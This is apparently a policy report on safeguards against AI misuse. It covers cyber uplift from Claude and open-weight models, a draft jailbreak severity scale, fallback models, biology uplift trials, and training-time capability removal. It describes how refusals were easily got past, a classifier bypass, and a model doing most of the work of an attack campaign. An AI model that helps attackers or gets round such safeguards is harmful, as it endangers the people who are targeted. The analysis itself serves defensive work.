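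The campaign took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which never completed AISI's simulated attack. An AI system that cannot finish an attack unaided can evidently be very useful to people who can do the remaining 10 or 20 per cent of the work.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the share of the work Claude did, which is different from uplift. A group able to organise such a campaign might have succeeded without AI, given more people and more time. In that case, the uplift would be lower cost and greater speed, and perhaps the ability to attack more targets at once. Without a comparison to a similar campaign run without AI, nobody can say how much of the damage depended on the model. Still, the case makes it hard to treat an older model as safe merely because a newer one is more capable.

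### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic can investigate and ban the people behind such a campaign because Claude runs on its servers, but no provider can do this with an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

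AISI ran 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and the simulated network attacks. The results differed between the two:

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

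DeepSeek's result on the network attack implies a lag of more than seven months, longer than the headline estimate. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests, and it can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't stay on track through a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

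Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run than Opus. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

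1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, an invented figure, 70 independent attempts would give a 76 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the model lacks a skill that some step requires, every attempt will fail. Repeated failures on a real network may also alert the defenders. Low model prices therefore help attackers most with work they can do on their own computers, such as searching published code for flaws.

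AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but there are signs that the gap is still shrinking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as closing in on the American leaders in hacking. In August, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. That assessment is Z.ai's own, and people can remove the controls once they have downloaded the weights.

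### Rating a jailbreak against existing tools

If so much capability is already available, the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what it adds. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes and gives precedence to capability gain, which compares the jailbreak with existing tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however broad, easy to use or well known it is.

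Otherwise, reviewers add up the scores on all four axes. A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. Each level, up to CJS-4, is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the developer can't fix the problem quickly or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

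Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's bypass would score zero on that axis and so zero overall. Under the scale, the government would therefore have had little reason to suspend the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that outcome, but it is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and most definitions of uplift rest on the same principle.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak is severe in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today because the baseline has moved. The example doesn't separate learning about one flaw from getting better at finding flaws in general. Log4Shell became easy to find because people learned about that particular flaw, and today's scanners may still be unable to find an equally subtle one that nobody knows about. A model that could have discovered Log4Shell unaided in 2021 might discover something comparable now, and a jailbreak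 that unlocked this ability would be severe even if it had only been demonstrated on an old flaw.

Amazon's report raises the same difficulty, since Anthropic says the flaws it covers were already known. To rate such a jailbreak properly, reviewers would have to test what else it lets the model do, preferably on flaws that no scanner yet detects. The breadth axis is meant to measure some of this, but under the draft rules reviewers skip it if they score capability gain at zero.

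### The moving baseline

Fallback models are improving along with other models. Anthropic has already replaced Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 as its fallback for biology, but it still uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, even with its newest models. This keeps the fallback's ability to carry out attacks constant, but with every release, an engineer whose request goes to the fallback gets an answer further behind the best available. Anthropic will presumably retire Opus 4.8 eventually and have to choose a stronger fallback.

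Freely available models are improving at the same time, which changes what each safeguard achieves. Suppose a malicious user's chances of success in two successive years are as follows (all figures invented):

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| With the primary model | 50% | 70% |
| With the fallback model | 30% | 50% |
| With freely available tools | 20% | 45% |
| Reduction from using fallback | 20 points | 20 points |
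| Further reduction from refusing | 10 points | 5 points |

The user's chance of success after a fallback rises from 30 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the second. Measured by uplift, fallback still looks better in the second year, because it gives the user only 5 points more than a refusal would, down from 10. Refusing in the second year would lower the user's chance only to 45 per cent, and no safeguard on the provider's own models can lower it further.

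AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months gives a rough date for when one could match Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 was already available when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, an open-weight model should match Opus 4.8 by January 2027 at the latest if the gap holds. Refusing a cyber request would then deny the engineer an answer without protecting people any better than passing the request to Opus 4.8. There would still be a case for withholding the strongest model's answer for as long as that model was ahead of open-weight ones.

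AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, by finding and repairing flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. How much defenders can repair in those months depends partly on whether the provider's classifiers block them from using the strongest model for the work.

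## What weaker models can already do in biology

The gap between a primary model and its fallback is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, and different methods give very different results. Researchers can watch a model carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end because it happens on computers. In biology, someone still has to do the work in a laboratory, and that person may fail even if the model answers every question correctly.

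### Three ways of measuring uplift

Knowledge tests are the cheapest method. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of practical questions about problems in virology experiments. Human experts score about 22 per cent, and recent models score more than twice that. Such scores can overstate how useful a model would be to a novice, because experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. They can also understate a model's usefulness, because the tests usually allow one answer per question, while a real user could work with the model for hours.

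Planning exercises test a model together with its user. People write a plan for a difficult project, ideally some with a model and some without, and specialists grade the plans. Nobody carries the plans out, and a plan that specialists rate highly can still fail in the laboratory.

Laboratory trials come closest to real conditions because participants do the physical work. But researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous material, and the trials take so long that newer models are usually released before the results. If the work is so hard that few people finish, a trial also needs many participants to detect a difference.

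### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

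Participants worked on five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it in gene therapy. Staff gave safety training and stated the goal of each task, but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

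The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

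The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The second narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third meets it only when people who dropped out or missed sessions are excluded. The group with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean a lower success rate. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5 per cent.

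For the three core tasks together, the same analysis estimated a success rate 1.32 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's rate was 6.6 per cent, so the estimate is equivalent to about 8.7 per cent, and anything from 4.6 to 15.5 per cent would fit the data.

The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. With more than eight weeks, some participants might have gone on to finish the tasks.

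The trial is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the actual rates were much lower, which left about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against a large effect. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the group with models would complete the core tasks, about five times as many as did.

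The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

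The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### What the trial implies for today's fallback models

For most of the trial, the best models available to participants were from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last weeks. Claude Opus 5, which now answers Fable 5's flagged biology requests, came out about a year after the trial began. A newer model may well make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back in assembling DNA, but it is less clear that it would help with the manual skills they were learning from videos.

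The result could therefore understate how much Opus 5 helps a novice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, the trial was easier than a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The models' classifiers were also turned off, while Opus 5 has classifiers that block requests related to weapons.

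The trial also tested only one kind of user. Its participants resemble the people with basic technical training described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons. It did not test the well-resourced teams described in the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

### Larger effects in computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Its 57 novices answered questions or did programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer programming tasks, each either with models or without them.

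Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so novices with models got about 3.4 times as many answers right. That is the fairer number to compare with Hong and colleagues' 1.42, which is also a ratio of success rates.

Experts had also answered four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with models outscored them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

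The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2 per cent alone, and novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. The novices were evidently rejecting good answers or failing to get them, so the same models could give more uplift to someone who used them better.

Models gave no advantage on a long virology task, where people without them scored 58.2 per cent and people with them scored 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject. They suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused requests.

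The two studies used many of the same models, so better models can't explain most of the difference in results. The type of work probably explains more of it, since participants in one study had to give correct answers and those in the other had to produce living cells and working DNA. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing AI models, which Hong and colleagues' novices mostly lacked.

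### Developers' planning exercises

Anthropic has relied heavily on planning exercises since 2025. Its tests of Claude Opus 4 that year included trials where people planned how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in those trials notable. After these and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used the same model a few weeks later and showed no clear gain in finished work. The two results are compatible, because a laboratory trial can be too small to detect uplift that a company cannot rule out.

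For Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, Anthropic ran exercises with more highly trained people:

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison without the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 chemists with doctorates | Three of the ten, with internet only | Moderate uplift |
| Biological threats | Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI | None reported | Moderate to high uplift at most stages, by the teams' own account |
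| Protecting a crop from an invented disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

None of the biological threat plans survived review without critical gaps.

Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. The task was entirely defensive but required the kind of specialist knowledge that the threshold is about. In 16 hours, the pairs produced plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

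With only six teams, the ranking means little, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The more important result is that specialists had no visible advantage, but no group worked unaided, so nobody can tell how large their advantage would normally have been. The number of working days is also the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

Other specialists who tested Mythos 5 reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. They also found invented citations, arithmetic errors and over-optimistic plans, and needed their own expertise to catch these mistakes. In chemistry, the model gave more help to people who already knew more, so a novice and an expert can get very different amounts of uplift from the same model.

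### How Opus models compare with Mythos 5

Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback, scored 47 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test against 56 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5, the present fallback, has closed that gap. Anthropic's system cards give these scores for known biological threats:

| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
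| First long virology task | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.802 |
| Second long virology task | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.872 |

Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 is consistently ahead. On another test, about screening DNA orders, Opus 5 succeeded with 7 of 10 targets and Mythos 5 with 2, but Anthropic doubts that such differences would hold in practice. The comparison may also slightly favour Opus 5, because Anthropic tested several versions of it and reported the best score on each test.

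The tests for novel threats show similar results. In one, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will still assemble. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited this task to explain why it was restricting nearly all biology. Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein software by reasoning alone, without training for the task.

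However, every Claude model that Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards also beat that software. Mythos 5 had the highest typical score and stayed accurate when given misleading data that made Opus 4.8 perform worse, but six weeks later Opus 5 matched or beat it under every condition. The shell task supports Anthropic's claim that models have become capable in this field, but it gives no reason to expect that sending a request to Opus 5 is safer than sending it to Mythos 5.

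On an RNA sequence design task, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 when both started fresh, and slightly worse after both had studied eight earlier attempts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Opus 5 is weaker at long research projects, in which each result informs the next step.

The clearest evidence of a gap between the models comes from three runs of a larger project. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. In one run, an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal. In another, with a different effort setting, it delivered none after spending hours rechecking its work.

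Three runs are very few, and Opus 5 seems to have failed because it managed its time poorly rather than because it lacked knowledge. If so, a supervisor could tell it to stop checking and move on, and the gap would be smaller for a capable team than for someone who leaves the model to work alone.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also reported that its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. That comparison predates Opus 5, so it is better evidence about the original fallback than about the present one.

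Anthropic did not run exercises with human participants for Opus 5, reasoning that it was no more capable than Mythos 5 in biology. But Anthropic had relied on such exercises to judge Mythos 5, and the two models score about the same on automated tests. The new fallback has therefore not had the most useful test.

### What fallback removes and what it leaves

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning the ability to significantly help a novice with a known weapon. It does so as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be sure whether any model crosses that threshold, and it did the same for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. So when a request moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5, both models might be able to give that help.

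Fallback is meant to remove the extra help Fable 5 could give with novel threats. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. It expected the unrestricted model to speed up well-resourced teams of experts and materially improve their chances. It rated Opus 5 lower and wrote in August that the fallback "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user".

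Protection against known weapons depends on a second, narrower set of classifiers, which Anthropic had used on its models long before Fable 5. These block a small selection of weapons-related requests, and they cover Opus 5 as well. The two systems treat biology requests as follows:

| Request | Response | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday question about health or schoolwork | Fable 5 usually answers | No limit intended |
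| Dual-use research, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | The difference in ability between the two models |
| Narrow weapons-related request | Opus 5's classifiers block it | The accuracy of those classifiers |

A mistake in the third row is more serious than one in the second. If the broad classifier sends a dangerous request to Opus 5 and the narrow one misses it, the request will reach a model that Anthropic treats as CB-1, and the model's refusal training will be the only remaining safeguard. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of novices with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The questions were mostly dual-use and developers may have meant to allow them, so this finding shows how much biological help lies outside narrow blocks, not that the blocks fail.

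Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its later releases. In September, it again placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. If the newer models improve relative to Opus 5, falling back to Opus 5 will remove more help than it does now.

Some of the teams that could gain most from the stronger model may be able to avoid fallback altogether. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe states are currently making this a priority.

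### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

People who think biological risk from AI is overstated can cite the laboratory trial, in which models that outscored experts on written tests did not increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. Anthropic partly supports this view. It notes that AI usually does worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and it has not tried out the biological designs from its own exercises.

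Those who think the risk is understated reply that the trial tested old models on people who were still learning to use them. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got less from the models than the models could do alone, so better habits or software could increase uplift without a new model. Hong and colleagues also found that more than half of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, which was better than expected. That skill had seemed to require a teacher, so manual work may be less of a barrier than commonly thought.

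The evidence supports a limited version of the first view. In a mid-2025 trial, models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is unknown how much this has changed since. Models' improvement on written tests can't show this, because their scores were already high at the time of the trial.

The answer also affects whom fallback protects against. Suppose that the chances of completing a dangerous project are as follows (all figures invented):

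| | No model | With the fallback model | With the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who lacks laboratory skill | 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Skilled team that lacks specialist knowledge | 20% | 30% | 45% |

Switching to the fallback model lowers the novice's chance by 0.1 percentage points and the team's by 15. If a lack of hands-on skill is what limits the novice, a more knowledgeable model helps them little, so switching to a weaker one makes little difference. The skilled team can already do the physical work and may gain a great deal from better designs and planning. Fallback would then matter mostly for skilled teams, while blocking would remain the main protection against novices.

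A trial that gave one group Opus 5 and another Mythos 5 would test this directly, but it would have to be large. By a standard formula, it would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent, which is the size of Hong and colleagues' central estimate. It would need fewer people if it counted how many steps each person completed, or if it recruited people who already had the laboratory skills.

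## Removing dangerous capabilities during training

Capability removal, unlike refusal and fallback, doesn't depend on a classifier catching each harmful request. The developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data, remove the skill from a finished model, or skip the training that would have made the model good at it. The evidence is strongest for data filtering, and most of that evidence comes from biology and medicine.

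### How data filtering works

The text used to train a language model runs to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Developers therefore filter it automatically:

1. They decide what knowledge to remove and collect example documents that contain it, along with harmless documents on neighbouring subjects.
2. They train a classifier on these examples and use it to score the documents in the training set.
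3. They delete every document that scores above a threshold and add other text to make up the difference.
4. They train a model from scratch on the result. For comparison, they train an identical model on unfiltered text.
5. They test both models on the dangerous knowledge, on neighbouring skills such as ordinary biology, and on unrelated skills such as coding.

Without the unfiltered model for comparison, nobody could tell whether a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge came from the filter or from the model being too small to learn the subject.

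This classifier resembles the ones that guard live models, but its mistakes have different effects. A false positive deprives every future user of a little useful knowledge, and a false negative leaves one more dangerous document in the training data. Attackers can't get past this classifier by rephrasing a request, because it runs before they have access to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They tried to remove knowledge that is fairly harmless but close to what a weapons project would need, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology.

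Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for blocked terms, and a classifier then judged the content of any document that contained two or more of them. The keyword search cleared more than 90 per cent of documents using almost no computing power, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried deleting every document the keyword search caught. In the last phase of training, this removed 9.36 per cent of documents, compared with 4.96 per cent when the classifier made the final decision. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of the documents caught by keywords as harmless. In the earlier and much larger phase, both versions of the filter used only keywords and removed 8.42 per cent of documents.

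The models were hard to test because a model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

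### Resistance to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the missing knowledge back, as someone with an open-weight copy could. They trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's weights). The models remained substantially resistant to relearning throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

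The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same amount of training on Wikipedia articles. Models whose safeguards were added after their original training quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge when trained on the same articles. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore undo such a safeguard by accident, though this is much less likely with a filtered model.

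In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a low barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The WMDP collection and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the collection covers only the milder stand-in knowledge.

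That argument is strongest for novices. Someone who can assemble and check a large collection of weapons research already has much of the expertise the model would have supplied. A well-resourced group might be able to do it, and would then have a private model with no classifier monitoring its use. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that other methods of retraining might work better than theirs, so restoring the capability could take less effort than their result suggests.

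### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information about the removed subjects if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well on the subjects that the filter had removed. A user can paste a paper into the prompt, or the model can find one if it has a search tool.

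How much this weakens the safeguard depends on how much the model helps someone beyond what they could learn by reading the document themselves. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little, since a person with the same search tool could read the document directly. That is true of looking up a fact, but it is less convincing for a model that can combine twenty documents and spot the mistake in someone's plan. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in this experiment were too weak to test that kind of help.

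Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it encounters dangerous material. Models trained this way did badly on the questions even when given the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection against the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried one at a time, but no combination of defenses withstood retraining followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

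Removing dangerous knowledge from a hosted model could make misuse easier for a classifier to detect, because users would have to put the dangerous material into the conversation, where the classifier can read it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) adds that a capable model would also need to reason at length about a subject it was not trained on, which would give the classifier more text to judge.

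### A weaker filter at Anthropic

Anthropic's own experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, they compare how far each model is above that level:

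(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filtered model lost about one-third of the measured knowledge. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, coding or prose. Mathematics results rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

The two projects had different priorities, which probably explains part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that did not measurably reduce any useful skill. The unfiltered Anthropic model also had little knowledge of the subject, as its score of 33.7 per cent shows, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with a good knowledge of it. Chen and colleagues did not study retraining or prompts that supply the missing facts, leaving both for later research.

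Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on its own test and still filter poorly. Their most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written rules, but it cost too much to run on all the training text, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller, specially trained classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI, and suggest that real web pages were too different. A developer can find out whether a filter works only by training a model on the filtered text, which is expensive.

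### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is crude, because a news report about a war may contain only one sentence on a disease, and a long technical paper may mention a dangerous method only in passing. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term.

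The researchers tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces them so that it never sees them.

Small models aren't capable enough to show dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a substitute. They tried to train models that lacked medical knowledge but still knew biology, a closely related field. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

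They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model trained with computing power C reaches a certain error in predicting medical text, and that an unfiltered model reaches the same error with only C₀. Then:

slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest model, deleting documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than those tested.

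The 7,000-fold slowdown should be treated with some caution. The models in the study span about two orders of magnitude in computing power, so the figure seems to require extending the trend well below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. Simpler tests also showed that filtering weakened the models' medical ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a grading model rated their free-form answers on health as about ten times less likely to be correct. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no loss in other subjects.

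Rathi and Radford also retrained the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training:

| Safeguard (1.8-billion-parameter model) | Retraining text needed to restore medical ability (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Deleting documents | 1.5 |
| Masking tokens | 3 |
| Removing tokens | 13 |

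Deleting documents did only slightly better than RMU here, while O'Brien and colleagues found that the same kind of filter outperformed later safeguards by more than ten times. The studies differ in subject, model size, rival methods and what counts as recovery, so either result may depend on the set-up, and the tenfold advantage may not hold for document filtering in general.

Developers have worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with individual tokens removed from its data refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

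The likely reason is that the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. It struggled to make finer distinctions within the missing subject, such as telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble allowing questions on one while refusing questions on the other.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate if the model is large enough to learn the useful subjects from less text, but it lowers performance in general. Rathi and Radford also warn that the favourable trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

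### Unlearning and why it reverses

Developers have to filter data before training, so changing the filter means training the model again. Unlearning would be far more convenient, because the developer alters the weights of a finished model so that it loses one skill and keeps the others.

Some methods reverse the usual training objective, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. RMU trains the model so that dangerous text produces internal activations close to random noise, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their original pattern.

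Unlearning methods do well on tests given immediately after they are applied, but further training can undo their effects. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and against some attacks made through the prompt. Rathi and Radford found that their RMU model was initially worse at medical text than the filtered models, but recovered faster than any of them when trained again. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

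According to Jain and colleagues (2023), cited by O'Brien and colleagues, training a finished model rarely changes its underlying abilities. The model mostly learns a thin "wrapper" that controls when it uses them, and a little more training removes the wrapper. Refusal training has the same weakness. Pre-training spreads knowledge through billions of weights that also serve other purposes, so a short round of extra training can more easily block the usual route to a piece of knowledge than erase every trace of it.

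Unlearning could still be a useful extra layer for a model that stays on the provider's servers, because outsiders can't retrain it unless the provider sells fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain, a safeguard that a few hundred training steps can remove gives little protection.

### Making unlearning last

Developers can get round the problem by making a model unlearn the skill and then distilling it, which means training a new model from scratch to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that lies dormant in the old model's weights doesn't show in its outputs, so the new model learns little of it.

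Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that distilling a model after unlearning can work. According to Rathi and Radford, the new models could match models trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test was small, using models of up to 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of retraining. Distillation is also much less convenient than unlearning alone, because it requires training another model. It could still suit a developer that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

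Other attempts have had mixed results:

- Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out suppressed knowledge, then trains the model to suppress it under those conditions too. O'Brien and colleagues combined it with circuit breaking, and the pair performed about as well as circuit breaking alone, with better resistance to some prompt attacks.
- Gradient routing tries to confine a skill to one part of the network from the start of training, so that the developer can separate it from the rest later. In principle this needs less accurate labels than filtering does.
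- Teaching false information was a disappointment. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with errors and added them to the training text. The filtered models often scored higher on the biology questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

None of these results comes from a model anywhere near the size of a current commercial one.

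### Filtered models in public use

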